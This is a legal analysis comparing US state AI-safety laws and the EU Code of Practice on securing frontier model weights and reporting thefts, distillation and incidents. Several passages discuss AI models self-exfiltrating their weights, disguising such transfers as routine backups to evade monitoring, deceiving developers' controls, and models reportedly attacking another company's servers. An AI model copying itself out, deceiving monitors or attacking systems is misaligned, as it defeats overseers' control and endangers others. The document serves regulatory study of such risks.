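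The better reading is that weights are unreleased until outsiders can get the weights themselves. In the statute, "unreleased" describes the weights, and the legislature could have used its defined term "deploy" if it meant going on sale. Ending the protection when a model goes on sale would also defeat the purpose of the rule, since a copy stolen the day after launch is as dangerous as one stolen the day before. *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024), an article about SB 1047, urged lawmakers to use "release" for making weights and code available and "deployment" for running a system that uses them. The article is only weak evidence of what legislators meant a year later.

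The Code is clearer. Commitment 6 applies until the parameters are "publicly available for download or securely deleted", so selling access doesn't end it.

If a company gives a bank a copy of its weights under a confidential licence, to run on the bank's own computers, it has released them by the article's definition, which includes commercial transfers. Under the Code, the weights still need protection because the public can't download them. The state laws should probably be read the same way, but the company could reasonably argue that weights it has handed to a customer are no longer "unreleased".

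The Code also doesn't specify who has to make the weights public for the commitment to end. The commitment therefore appears to end even if a thief posts them online, though the company would still be responsible for any inadequate protection before the leak.

### Checkpoints, copies and smaller versions

The state laws define a model weight as a parameter "in a frontier model", and a frontier model as one whose training used more than 10^26 operations. Read literally, these definitions exclude checkpoints saved before training passes that threshold. For example, if a training run will use 4 × 10^26 operations, a checkpoint saved a fifth of the way through is the product of only 0.8 × 10^26, so it would contain no "model weights".

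That reading is probably wrong. The laws also apply to a company that has only started to train a frontier model, which makes sense only if a model can count as a frontier model before its training passes the threshold. The question matters more for a checkpoint saved just below the threshold than for very early ones, which can't do much.

Compressed copies are easier to classify, and the laws probably cover them. A company can shrink a model by rounding its weights, for example from 16 bits each to four. The rounded weights differ slightly from the originals, but they still come from training and still determine the model's outputs. It would also be odd if rounding a stolen copy took it outside the law.

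A version that the developer fine-tunes itself also falls within the state laws, because the count of operations includes the original training run. The laws are less clear about versions that a customer fine-tunes. A similar question arises with transparency reports, which a developer must publish for a "substantially modified" model. *More on SB 53* asks whether that duty applies when an unrelated company made the changes. For weight security, the sensible answer depends on who holds the copy, because a developer can secure a customer's version on the developer's own servers but not one that somebody made at home from published weights.

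Small models can fall outside the state laws even when they are very capable. Developers often train a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, which is called distillation. If the smaller model's own training used 3 × 10^25 operations, it probably isn't a frontier model under these laws, though it would exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25. The New York State Senate's June 2025 text of the RAISE Act would have included a model distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million, but the amended act dropped that rule.

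The Code (Samwald et al.) also expressly addresses different versions of one model, and generally includes the most advanced versions, those in wide use, and those with few or no safety measures. A version that hasn't been trained to refuse dangerous requests may never be sold, but a thief who wanted to misuse it wouldn't have to undo such training.

### Weights in someone else's hands

Developers often keep weights on a cloud company's computers and sometimes give outside evaluators deep access to a model to test it. Neither arrangement makes the weights public. In the state laws, "deploy" also excludes giving a third party access mainly to develop or evaluate the model, and the Illinois General Assembly added "researching" to those purposes. The weights therefore still count as unreleased, even if "unreleased" means "not yet on sale".

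The state laws don't limit the weight-security item to computers that the developer owns. The June RAISE text covered only models "within the large developer's control", but the amended text has no such limit. A framework would therefore be incomplete if it described the developer's own offices but ignored the cloud company holding the weights, particularly in New York, where the description must be detailed. Storing someone else's model doesn't make the cloud company a frontier developer, so these laws give it no framework duty of its own, and the developer has to control it by contract.

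The Code requires more care with evaluators, who must have appropriate information security. The signatory must also consider the risks of giving them deeper access to the model. Evaluators may not need a copy of the weights, because the signatory can let them work through an interface, on its premises or on hardware it supplies. These options matter because the signatory must give some evaluators access to the version with the fewest safety measures.

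### Reading, changing and taking

The state laws and the Code also differ in which acts they cover. The table compares the weight-security item in the state laws with Commitment 6 of the Code.

| Act | State laws | The Code |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider copies the weights to another server | Yes | Yes |
| An insider secretly alters the weights | Yes | Yes |
| An insider opens the weights without permission but moves nothing | Probably not | Yes |
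| A criminal uses the model through a stolen customer login | No | Probably |
| A rival trains its own model on the outputs | No | Arguably |
| A departing researcher takes training methods | No | Partly |

The state laws' weight-security item probably doesn't cover an employee who, without permission, loads the weights on one of the company's own servers and asks the model questions that the public version would refuse to answer. The employee hasn't changed the weights or sent them anywhere. Most people wouldn't say that loading a file into a computer's memory "transfers" it, though one could argue that it does. The same laws' definition of a reportable incident lists "unauthorized access" separately from modification and exfiltration, which suggests that the legislatures deliberately left access out of the weight-security item.

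Summaries of the laws can obscure whether they cover access. In *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*, Nee writes that Illinois requires safeguards against "theft, tampering and unauthorized access" from January 2027. The Illinois law's weight-security item doesn't mention access, and the framework duty begins a year later. A company that wants to prevent copying will usually restrict reading too, but a framework that describes only alarms for large transfers could satisfy the state laws and still fail to detect an employee who reads the weights without making a large transfer.

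Commitment 6 expressly covers unauthorised access. It doesn't list modification among the dangers, but the Security Goal must cover hostile insiders, including those who sabotage weights they have permission to open.

A stolen login lets an attacker use a model without obtaining its weights, as when a group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview through a contractor's access in April 2026. The company can close the account, leaving the attacker with only the answers already received. The June RAISE text covered "misuse" of a model and counted some unauthorized use as a safety incident, but the amended act from the New York State Senate does neither. The Code's reference to "unauthorised access" is broad enough to include such use, although its detailed controls mostly concern people and software with access to the parameters.

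No state law counts training methods as model weights. The Code's Commitment 6 protects models and their physical infrastructure, so it doesn't clearly cover methods either. However, the Code's glossary includes a model's "associated assets" in its definition of exfiltration, and the general network controls would make it harder to steal a file describing a method. Those controls would do little to stop a researcher from taking a remembered method to a rival. Developers mainly rely on trade-secret law and contracts for that.

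### Distillation at scale

Distillation becomes contentious when a company trains its own model on the answers of a rival's model without permission. The company sends the rival's model many prompts, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The new model has different weights and rarely matches the original exactly, but it can gain valuable abilities much more cheaply this way than if the company developed them from scratch.

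Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories of distilling its Claude models. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, so a limit on each account might not have caught them. Anthropic instead looked for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods and thousands of near-identical prompts.

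In a joint advisory in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made wider accusations. They name six Chinese firms and allege that Moonshot used "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model. Some of the advisory's details are doubtful. It lists GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August of that year. China's Ministry of Commerce called the American claims "groundless and legally unsound", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026).

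Even if every accusation is true, nobody modified or transferred Claude's weights, so the weight-security item in the state laws doesn't apply. The item doesn't require a developer to address distillation in its framework, but a developer that promised there to detect it would have to keep that promise.

The argument that security duties cover distillation is stronger under the Code. Someone who opens fraudulent accounts to get around a ban has gained unauthorised access to the model in the ordinary sense. Anthropic also warns that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, which could make the resulting risk systemic. But none of the 25 controls in Appendix 4 specifically targets distillation. A signatory may do more against it through safety measures, and the Code's examples of these include vetting users and monitoring outputs. The AI Office could reasonably ask how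 a signatory deals with distillation, but it would be hard to show that a successful campaign proves a breach.

The June RAISE text treated some distilled models as frontier models, which could have imposed duties on the company that did the distilling if it was large enough and the model had a connection to New York. But the text defined distillation as a "supervised" technique, which roughly means training on examples of good answers. Anthropic says that DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores. A company that relied only on such grades could have argued that the definition didn't cover its method.

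Technical defences may matter more than any of these provisions. EconoTimes reports that new safeguards cut the data distillers could collect by 90% to 99%, according to Anthropic's early results.

### The exemption for models weaker than an open one

Commitment 6 of the Code exempts a model whose capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that anyone can download. The argument for this exemption is that theft adds little risk if a criminal can already get something better for free. Protecting an obsolete model as carefully as the latest one would also take security staff away from more important work. The exemption is cautious, since a closed model that only equals an open one doesn't qualify.

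The state laws have no such exemption. An old model trained with more than 10^26 operations remains a frontier model even if people can download better ones. The laws' definitions of "catastrophic risk" exclude danger from information that is already public, but only if the information is available from "a source other than a foundation model". A developer therefore can't claim this exclusion by arguing that an open model already gives criminals the same help.

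The difficulty with the European exemption is deciding which model is inferior. The Code lists 14 kinds of capability that could create systemic risk, including cyberattacks, weapons, persuasion and automated AI research, and one model may be better at some and worse at others. Here are invented scores out of 100:

| Capability | Closed model | Open model A | Open model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 60 | 75 | 50 |
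| Biology | 70 | 55 | 80 |
| AI research | 50 | 70 | 60 |
| Average | 60 | 67 | 63 |

On average, the closed model is worse than both open models, A and B. But it is better than A at biology and better than B at cyberattacks, so neither open model beats it at everything. The glossary requires the signatory to compare single model versions, so it can't combine A's skill at cyberattacks with B's skill at biology. This is stricter than the argument for the exemption requires, because a criminal could download both open models.

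Average capability is a poor test, because a model with a low average could still be the best available at helping someone make a pathogen. Since the Code aims to reduce systemic risk, the exemption should apply only if one open model is better at every capability that matters to those risks, though it needn't be better at others.

Commitment 6 doesn't specify how to test this, but the Code has a stricter procedure for deciding whether one model is as safe as another. The new model must score no higher on any relevant benchmark, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. The signatory must also look for other differences that could increase the risk and allow a margin for uncertainty. A similar procedure would be sensible here. The signatory should also test its model without refusals. A model that declines to answer questions about pathogens will score badly on them,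 but a thief could soon get around its refusals.

Even a well-measured comparison with open models can miss some of the harm from theft. A thief might use an old model's weights to find tricks that also work on the company's newer models, or value the old model because it is much cheaper to run. The comparison also doesn't account for tampering. If someone secretly alters the weights of an old model that a hospital still uses, the existence of a better open model doesn't protect the patients. Tampering can also harm customers when a company publishes its weights but continues to run its own copy, and Commitment 6 no longer applies after publication. The AI Act's duty to provide adequate protection still applies in both cases, so a signatory would be unwise to stop guarding a model that people rely on because of the exemption.

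The exemption will also cover more models if open ones improve quickly. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) reports researchers' view that open models are helping China close the gap with the United States. If the best open model overtook each closed model eight months after its launch, the Code would require a signatory to protect a model sold for two years only for its first eight months. Distillation could shorten that period further. A rival could train a model on a closed model's answers, improve it and publish it, which could end the signatory's duty under Commitment 6 to protect the original, even if the rival never had access to the original's weights.

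## When unauthorized access to weights must be reported

If someone steals a frontier model's weights, the developer generally doesn't have to tell California, New York or Illinois until the theft leads to a death or an injury. In the European Union, signatories to the Code appear to have five days to report the theft even if it has harmed nobody. But the Code relies on a definition in the AI Act that suggests a theft must cause harm before it has to be reported.

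### The injury condition in the state laws

The three state laws use the term "critical safety incident" for an event that a developer must report. California's SB 53, from the State of California, lists four kinds, and the other two states have the same list:

1. unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of a frontier model's weights "that results in death or bodily injury"
2. harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
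3. loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
4. a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, if this demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it

All frontier developers must report these incidents, even developers too small to need a published framework, but only large developers can be fined for not reporting.

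The weights category covers a broad range of acts, including reading the weights, which the laws' security item probably leaves out. It applies to released weights as well as unreleased ones. The injury can be as minor as a broken wrist, whereas a catastrophic risk must threaten more than 50 people or over $1 billion of property. But somebody must be physically hurt, so the developer would have nothing to report if thieves used a stolen model to take $900 million from bank accounts.

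None of the laws explains how directly the theft must cause the injury. Copying a file never hurts anyone by itself, so "results in" must cover at least some harm that depends on the thief's later choices, or almost no theft would qualify. If criminals steal a model and use it nine months later to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies, the theft has probably resulted in the death. The link is much weaker if they carried out the attack by other means and used the model only to translate their ransom note.

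Very large property losses can count as harm from a catastrophic risk, but only if the model gave expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control. For example, $2 billion of damage would count if a stolen model attacked banks by itself, but probably not if the thieves directed each step of the attack.

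A developer could fairly conclude that the legislatures were not thinking of its own commercial losses, such as the value of stolen weights. The theft itself could arguably be the loss, since the laws define property to include intangible property and a leading model's weights may be worth more than $1 billion. But when a person steals the weights, the model hasn't done any of the three things. The argument works better for self-exfiltration, because the model has then evaded its developer's control. Even then, the developer still has its own copy, and the laws exclude any fall in the value of a company's equity from property damage.

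The deception category is the only one that doesn't depend on actual harm, and it covers some self-exfiltration. A model that disguised the transfer of its weights as a routine backup would be deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, and a copy running on outside servers would also be strong evidence of increased catastrophic risk. But a model that used an unmonitored open connection might not have deceived anyone. If it hadn't, the transfer wouldn't be reportable until it caused an injury or a catastrophe.

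The exception for evaluations covers only tests "designed to elicit this behavior", so a developer couldn't use it to excuse a model that deceived its monitors during an ordinary test of programming skill.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. Assuming the attack injured nobody and did less than $1 billion of damage, California could require a report only if the models had deceived OpenAI to get past its controls, because an attack on another company's servers isn't enough by itself.

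### The wider trigger that New York dropped

The June 2025 text of the RAISE Act would have required reports much earlier. It defined a "safety incident" as a known case of critical harm, or certain other events that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". These events included the theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorized access or escape of a model's weights. They also included unauthorized use of the model and the critical failure of a technical or administrative control.

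The condition about increased risk would have excluded trivial events. If criminals had stolen a readable copy of a model that could help make a biological weapon, the developer would have had to report the theft within 72 hours of learning of it. If they had stolen an encrypted copy without the key, or a model too weak to help cause serious harm, the theft would have increased the risk only slightly.

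A developer would have had to make this judgment itself, when it had strong reasons to play down the danger, and the phrase "demonstrable evidence" gave it some room to do so. But an investigator could have challenged the judgment later, and a company that had just lost its best model would have struggled to argue that the risk hadn't increased.

The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), which contains the amended act, replaced this definition with California's but kept the 72-hour deadline. New York therefore requires faster reporting than California, but for a theft the 72 hours can't begin until someone has been killed or injured or a catastrophe has occurred.

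### Whether a harmless theft is reportable in the EU

Article 55(1)(c) of the EU AI Act (2024) requires providers of models with systemic risk to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office "without undue delay", and to national authorities where appropriate. Article 3(49), which the European Commission (2025) quotes in draft guidance, defines a serious incident as an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that directly or indirectly causes one of several harms. The definition lists death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment, but not theft of weights.

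Measure 9.3 of the Code gives signatories five days to report a "serious cybersecurity breach, including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights". The Code defines exfiltration broadly enough to include accessing stored weights without permission.

Samwald and colleagues also write in the glossary that where the chapter uses a term defined in Article 3 of the Act, the Act's definition applies and prevails over any competing interpretation. "Serious incident" is one of those terms, so although the Code sets a deadline for reporting exfiltration, the definition it adopts seems to exclude exfiltration unless harm follows.

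#### The case for waiting

A company that did not want to report a breach could argue that Measure 9.3 only sets deadlines for events that already meet the Act's definition, so the five-day deadline applies to a breach only if it has also caused one of the listed harms. The deadline would still have some purpose, because the company would have to report a breach that seriously damaged property within five days instead of 15. The Commission's position that the Code adds no obligations beyond those in the Act supports this argument.

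The company could add that a theft without harm is what the Code calls a "near miss", a situation in which a serious incident could have occurred "but ultimately did not". Signatories don't have to report near misses separately, but they consider them when assessing risks and may have to include patterns of near misses in the report on a later incident. This part of the argument is weak because nobody can rule out eventual harm while a thief still has the weights.

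#### The case for reporting

Measure 9.3 lists exfiltration, alongside deaths and infrastructure failures, as an outcome that requires a report. This suggests that the drafters cared about the theft itself and not only what a thief did later, especially since they defined it so that merely opening the file is enough. Signatories have also agreed to interpret the Code in light of its purpose, and an early report reduces systemic risk far more than one made after an attack. That general agreement can't override an express rule about definitions, but it can help decide whether the two texts conflict.

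They would not conflict if theft of weights were "serious harm to property" under the Act. The weights are valuable partly because competitors don't have them, and theft destroys that advantage. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also protects intellectual property in its article on property. However, the developer still has an undamaged copy, and the definition seems aimed at harm that AI does to people and their belongings, not at crimes against AI companies.

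The words "of an AI system" cause another difficulty, because a burglary at a data centre involves the company's servers and isn't obviously an incident of an AI system. Recital 115, from the European Commission, fits general-purpose models better, because it refers to a serious incident caused by the model's "development or use". The Code's glossary defines use to include use by "other actors", so a thief's use should count. This makes later harm reportable, but it doesn't settle whether the theft itself is reportable on the day it happens.

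#### What the Commission has published

The Commission's draft guidance from September 2025 covers the reporting duty for high-risk AI systems under Article 73. It expressly excludes the duty for general-purpose models, so it doesn't settle when unauthorized access to their weights must be reported. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance* notes the exclusion and advises companies subject to both duties to align their reporting processes. Because the two duties share a definition, the Commission's interpretation of it for high-risk systems could still influence how it treats stolen weights.

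On 4 November 2025 the Commission published a reporting template for general-purpose models. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*, companies can use it to demonstrate compliance with Article 55(1)(c) itself. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a law firm's account of the template, repeats the five-day deadline for exfiltration without limiting it to thefts that cause harm. This suggests that the Commission expects a report even when a theft causes no harm, but the evidence isn't strong because the template follows the Code's wording and so has the same ambiguity.

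A signatory that discovers a theft should report it within five days. Otherwise, it would probably break its commitment under the Code, which explicitly mentions exfiltration. The Commission would have more trouble proving a breach of the Act, and only the Act is binding. A provider that hasn't signed the Code has a reasonable argument for waiting until harm occurs. But waiting would be risky, because the AI Office could adopt the property argument, and signatories have agreed to read the Code together with any guidance the office issues.

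### Six events compared

In every row of the table, the developer knows about the event, and no harm has followed unless the row mentions an injury. The three state laws share a column because their definitions are the same. "AI Act alone" applies to a provider that hasn't signed the Code.

| Event | Three state laws | June 2025 RAISE text (replaced) | AI Act alone | The Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
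| A foreign state silently copies the weights | No | Probably | Doubtful | Probably, within five days |
| Thieves copy the weights, and months later someone is injured | Yes, after the injury | Probably, after the theft | Yes, if the injury is serious | Probably, after the theft |
| An insider opens the weights but takes nothing | No | Only if it shows increased risk | No | Arguably |
| A model copies itself out | Only if it deceives the developer and shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Probably | Doubtful | Probably, within five days |
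| An attacker uses the model through a stolen customer login | No | Only if it shows increased risk | No | Probably not |
| An employee accidentally publishes the weights | No | Probably | Doubtful | Arguably |

No reporting deadline starts until the developer knows of or suspects an incident, so a theft that goes undetected may never be reported. Measure 9.1 of the Code partly addresses this by requiring signatories to check police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. Signatories must also tell users and other outsiders about any direct channels for reporting incidents, so a researcher who found a stolen model for sale on a criminal forum would know whom to contact. None of the state laws requires developers to look for incidents in this way, though a large developer's framework must describe how it identifies them.

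A developer may never report an injury that occurs months after the theft of its model. The stolen copy runs on computers the developer can't monitor, so the developer has no logs of what the thief did with it. If hackers use the copy to attack a hospital, police may not know which model they used, and even a developer that knows about the theft may have no reason to connect it with the attack. In the three states, the developer has nothing to report until somebody makes that connection.

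If an insider views the weights without copying them, the duty to report under the Code depends on whether the breach is "serious". An engineer opening an old checkpoint out of curiosity would hardly count as a serious breach, but a contractor with links to a foreign intelligence service opening the newest model's weights probably would.

If a stolen login belongs to an engineer and gives access to the weights themselves, the Code would treat the event much like a theft of the weights. A customer's login doesn't give the attacker access to the weights, so the state laws' weights category wouldn't apply even if the attacker used the model to injure someone. The Code might require a report in that case, because Measure 9.3 also covers serious harm to a person's health and cyberattacks to which the signatory's model has contributed.

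Accidental publication does not fit the Code's definition of exfiltration well. The employee who posted the file may have been authorised to handle it, and the people who download it are not taking it from secure storage. But the downloaders are unauthorised, and the Code treats accidental leaks as an insider threat. A signatory would be wise to report, particularly because the leak may already be public knowledge. In the three states, it is unclear whether a mistaken upload counts as "exfiltration", but this matters only if an injury follows.

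### Deadlines and recipients

| | California | New York | Illinois | The Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Five days for exfiltration |
| What starts it | Discovering the incident | Determining that one occurred, or learning enough for a reasonable belief | Learning enough for a reasonable belief | Becoming aware of the model's involvement |
| Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
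| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General | AI Office and, as applicable, national authorities |
| Updates | Optional | Optional | Optional | At least every four weeks, then a final report |

California's reporting duty is already in force. New York's and Illinois's begin on 1 January 2027, and only the framework and audit provisions of the Illinois law start later (Wilson Sonsini, 2026).

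The event that starts a reporting deadline matters almost as much as the deadline's length. In California, a company could claim that it hadn't "discovered" an incident until its investigation was complete. Illinois leaves less room for delay, because the 72 hours begin once the company knows enough to form a reasonable belief. New York's law mentions both a determination and a reasonable belief, joined by "or". A developer might try to choose the later date, but this would make the reasonable-belief test almost useless. The state senator who sponsored the law evidently saw that test as an improvement on California's law, since the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* lists it among the act's added protections.

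Suppose police tell a developer on 1 June that hackers who injured a hospital patient seem to have used weights stolen from the company, and its engineers confirm this on 10 June. If the police had good evidence, the New York and Illinois reports are due on 4 June. The California report is due on 16 June if the company discovered the incident when the police called, or on 25 June if it did so only when its engineers finished. Under the Code, a reasonable suspicion is enough, so a report on the theft is due by 6 June. If the company had known about the theft since January, the Code's deadline would probably have passed months earlier.

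For other outcomes, the Code gives a signatory two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days to report a death, and 15 days to report serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. If the attack had permanently disabled the hospital's systems, the signatory might have had to report by 3 June. All of these deadlines allow for unspecified "exceptional circumstances".

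The 24-hour rule in the three states has the same gap as the ordinary deadlines, which limits its value as an early warning. It applies when a "critical safety incident" poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. A theft isn't a critical safety incident until it has injured someone, unless it falls into another category. If a gang stole a model and announced that it would attack a hospital the next morning, the literal wording wouldn't require the developer to call the police. The rule would help only once someone had been hurt and others were still in danger.

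The 24-hour report goes to an authority suited to the danger, such as the police, and the ordinary report goes to the AI regulator. The laws don't make clear whether the 24-hour report replaces the ordinary one, so a careful developer would send both.

### What the reports contain

California and New York require their reporting systems to include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. Illinois requires the developer's report to contain the first three. A developer could satisfy any of these laws without explaining how the thieves got in, what they took, or whether they still have access. The New York office could use its rulemaking power to require some of these details, because the New York State Senate listed information gathered after an incident among the subjects for which the office may consider new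 reporting requirements.

The first report under the Code must include much more:

- when the incident started and ended
- the harm and the people affected
- the chain of events
- the model involved
- the available evidence of the model's involvement
- the signatory's response
- any action it recommends to the authorities

If a signatory doesn't yet know something, it must say so in the report. By the final report, it must add an analysis of the root cause and any relevant patterns from its monitoring. The root-cause requirement mainly concerns incidents in which the model's outputs caused the harm, so it doesn't fit theft by a person well. But it also covers failures of the signatory's protections, which should include the weakness the thief used.

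The signatory must update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and send the final report within 60 days of resolving it. An incident counts as resolved once the signatory has corrected the harm, "if possible", and has assessed and reduced the related systemic risks. Stolen weights can't be recovered, so without the words "if possible" the signatory might have to send updates for as long as the stolen model remained dangerous.

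Samwald and colleagues note in the Code's recitals that information about an incident is often scattered and may be lost or overwritten before a company realises what has happened. Signatories therefore have to track relevant information in advance, and Measure 9.4 requires them to keep it for at least five years from the date of the document or the incident, whichever is later. If weights are stolen slowly and without being noticed, old access logs may be the only evidence of when the theft began.

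### Confidentiality

The three state laws exempt incident reports from public-records requests, but officials may share them within government. In California, the Attorney General or the Office of Emergency Services may send a report to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or an appropriate state agency, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security. New York's office may share reports with other "governmental entities" at its discretion, which seems broad enough to include other states. The shared copies remain exempt from New York's public-records law.

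Under the Code, the AI Office must handle reports according to Article 78 of the AI Act, which protects confidential information. Signatories may remove details only when other EU law requires it, so they can't withhold the description of a security flaw from the AI Office just because it is embarrassing or commercially sensitive.

The states will publish only combined and anonymised information. California's first annual summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. New York's first is due on 1 January 2028, and the Illinois General Assembly set 1 January 2029 for that state's first summary. Because there are so few frontier developers, an unusual incident may be hard to anonymise, so officials may have to leave out most of the detail.

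None of these laws requires the developer to warn other developers. If thieves got in through a flaw in software that every large developer uses, the others would depend on the victim or an official choosing to warn them.

Confidentiality may also be weaker for a company that reports voluntarily. SB 53 doesn't prevent a developer from telling the state about a theft that has injured nobody, but the public-records exemption covers a "report of a critical safety incident", and such a theft usually isn't one. Another exemption might protect the document, but a cautious lawyer would want to identify that exemption before sending it.

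In California, both developers and members of the public can submit reports confidentially through a portal linked from Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Cal OES must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review those from the public.

### Property damage in the whistleblower chapter

SB 53 has two definitions of a critical safety incident. Under the reporting chapter, a theft of weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. The whistleblower chapter also includes thefts that result in "damage to, or loss of, property", and it covers all foundation models, not only frontier models.

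The wider definition has the limited effect of helping determine which employees the chapter protects, namely those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A security engineer whose job is to stop thieves from using a stolen model for bank fraud should qualify. But the disclosure must still concern either a breach of the developer's duties under the act or a catastrophic risk that specifically and substantially endangers people's health or safety. An engineer who reported a theft that had only cost customers money might not meet either condition, since the company had no duty to report it.

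In the same bill, the legislature included property damage in the whistleblower chapter's definition but left it out of the reporting chapter's. This makes it harder to argue that "bodily injury" in the reporting chapter was a drafting mistake. Illinois uses the narrower definition for both purposes, and New York's amended act has no whistleblower chapter.

### Whether the injury threshold makes sense

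A reporting threshold keeps officials from being overwhelmed with reports. Large companies often find accounts with more access than they should have, and engineers sometimes open files they shouldn't. If ten developers each found 30 such cases a year, a rule that covered every unauthorized access would produce 300 reports, almost all of them useless. The staff who wrote them would also have less time to fix the problems.

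This is a good reason to set a threshold for reporting unauthorized access, but a weak reason to set one for reporting theft. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. Even if several thefts remain secret, a rule that covered only the theft of complete copies would probably produce very few reports, and officials would want to read all of them.

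Reports can also expose security weaknesses. A state office that collected detailed accounts of break-ins at every leading AI developer would be an attractive target for spies. California's legislature found that incident reports could threaten public safety or "compromise the response to an incident" if disclosed, so it made them confidential. The states also require only a short notice that someone has stolen a model, which would help attackers much less than a full technical report.

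Any rule that requires companies to tell the government about thefts they discover might lead them to look less hard. This concern is real but probably smaller for weights than for minor security flaws, because a developer has strong commercial reasons to find out whether a competitor has its best model. Protecting companies that report promptly could reduce the concern further. Samwald and colleagues state that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, a principle that act legal compares with the EU's rules on personal-data breaches but says has yet to be proven in practice.

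The cost of waiting for an injury is that officials lose the period in which a warning would be most useful. They couldn't recover the weights, but they could do other things:

- intelligence agencies might recognise the thief's methods and trace the copy
- police could seize a server before the thief sold the weights to others
- hospitals and utilities could fix the software flaws that the model is good at finding
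- companies that make DNA to order could check suspicious orders more carefully

Most of these steps become less useful with time, and some are worthless after an attack. The California and New York legislatures both wrote that timely reporting should inform authorities of "ongoing and emerging risks", but the injury condition defeats that aim for stolen weights.

The June 2025 RAISE text was a sensible compromise because it covered theft even if no one had been injured, but excluded events that didn't increase the risk of critical harm. A simpler rule might work even better. It would require developers to report any confirmed theft of a usable copy of the weights, but to report lesser access only when there was evidence of serious danger. This would avoid most trivial reports without making officials wait until someone was harmed.

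A large developer can also close the gap for itself by promising in its published framework to tell the state about any theft of weights within three days. The promise would be enforceable until the developer changed it.

### Other breach-reporting laws

General laws on security breaches may require some of the reports that the AI laws don't. The most useful could be the EU's NIS2 directive, which covers cloud and data-centre providers, among others. Under the Commission's 2024 implementing rules for such companies, an incident is significant if it causes, or could cause, the exfiltration of trade secrets, which would normally include secret model weights. The company must send an early warning within 24 hours, even if no harm has occurred yet. However, the warning goes to a national cybersecurity authority, which might not know how to respond to the theft of an AI model. Developers with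 large cloud businesses, such as Google and Microsoft, fall under the directive, but a company that only sells access to its own model might argue that it isn't a cloud provider.

In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission's 2023 rules require listed companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. The theft of its best model could easily be material to a company that sells little else, but might not be to a much larger company with many other products. The disclosure is public, so other developers and possible targets would learn about the theft, though the company needn't reveal technical details that would hamper its response. The rules don't apply to developers without listed securities.

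CIRCIA, a 2022 federal law, provides for companies in critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents within 72 hours. Whether it covers a particular AI developer depends on the implementing rules from CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency.

Laws on personal data are poorly suited to weight theft. They would apply if the thieves also took customers' conversations or account details, but it is less clear whether they cover theft of the weights alone. European data-protection authorities said in 2024 that a model trained on personal data isn't always anonymous, so a theft might count as a data breach if someone could extract people's information from the model. The duty to report would then depend on what the model had memorised about individuals, which has little to do with how dangerous the model is.

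A developer's customers may have reporting duties too. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* explains that the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires financial companies to report major technology incidents. If thieves took a bank's licensed copy of a model in a major attack on its systems, the bank would have to tell its financial supervisor. The developer would probably learn of the theft only if the licence required the bank to notify the developer.

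## Prescribing controls or requiring disclosure: the arguments

The EU's Code lists controls for protecting weights, while the three state laws let each developer choose its own controls, as long as it publishes and follows them. Many recent proposals resemble the state laws, and *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on making developers implement and publish safety frameworks. But that consensus concerns AI safety in general. Weight security is a special case, because publishing a description of a company's defences is riskier than publishing most safety-test results.

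### Four kinds of duty

In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) sort rules by whether they target the planning, acting or results stage of a company's work. Disclosure adds a fourth kind of duty. The examples are invented.

- A prescriptive duty names the controls a company must adopt: "Encrypt all stored weights."
- An outcome-based duty sets a result and leaves the method to the company: "Keep out any group of ten professional hackers."
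- A management-based duty makes the company study its risks, write a plan and, usually, follow it: "Work out how someone could steal your weights, decide what to do about it, and do it."
- A disclosure duty makes the company tell the public or a regulator what it does: "Publish a description of how you protect your weights."

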